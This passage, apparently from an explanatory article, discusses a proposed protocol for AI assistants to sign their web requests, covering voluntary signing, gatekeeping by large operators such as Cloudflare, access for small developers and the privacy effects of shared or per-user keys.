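Signing is voluntary. Wang and colleagues, who built FP-Agent, object that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves and that honest ones may identify themselves inconsistently. An honest vendor may also hesitate to sign, because signing makes its assistant easier for websites to recognise and block.

Meunier and Major accept this limit. They designed the protocol to let honest software identify itself to websites, and they warn that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a bot, a person or an attacker. Signing can still protect a name against impostors if its owner signs every request. It can't help a website find assistants that give no name. For those, the website still needs behavioural detection or a confirmation step that applies to everyone.

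Signing could also strengthen large operators. If websites admit only assistants they have heard of, they may still turn away a new developer with a valid signature. Cloudflare requires registration before it treats an operator as verified, so one company's list could affect access to many sites. Under its charter, the working group should avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and consider the effects on the openness of the web.

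The protocol is open to small developers. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking permission, which costs far less than buying a block of network addresses. Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, so it isn't limited to a few large companies. Websites could still shut out small developers, however, because the draft lets each site decide whom to admit.

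How much privacy users lose depends on who shares a key. If all of an assistant's users share one, a signature reveals which assistant they use, much as a user-agent string reveals their browser. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a particular person because websites could use them for tracking. Giving each user an identifier brings that risk back, although the operator could reduce it by using a different identifier for the same user on every website. Two shops could then each ban an abusive account but couldn't tell from the identifiers that they had the same customer.
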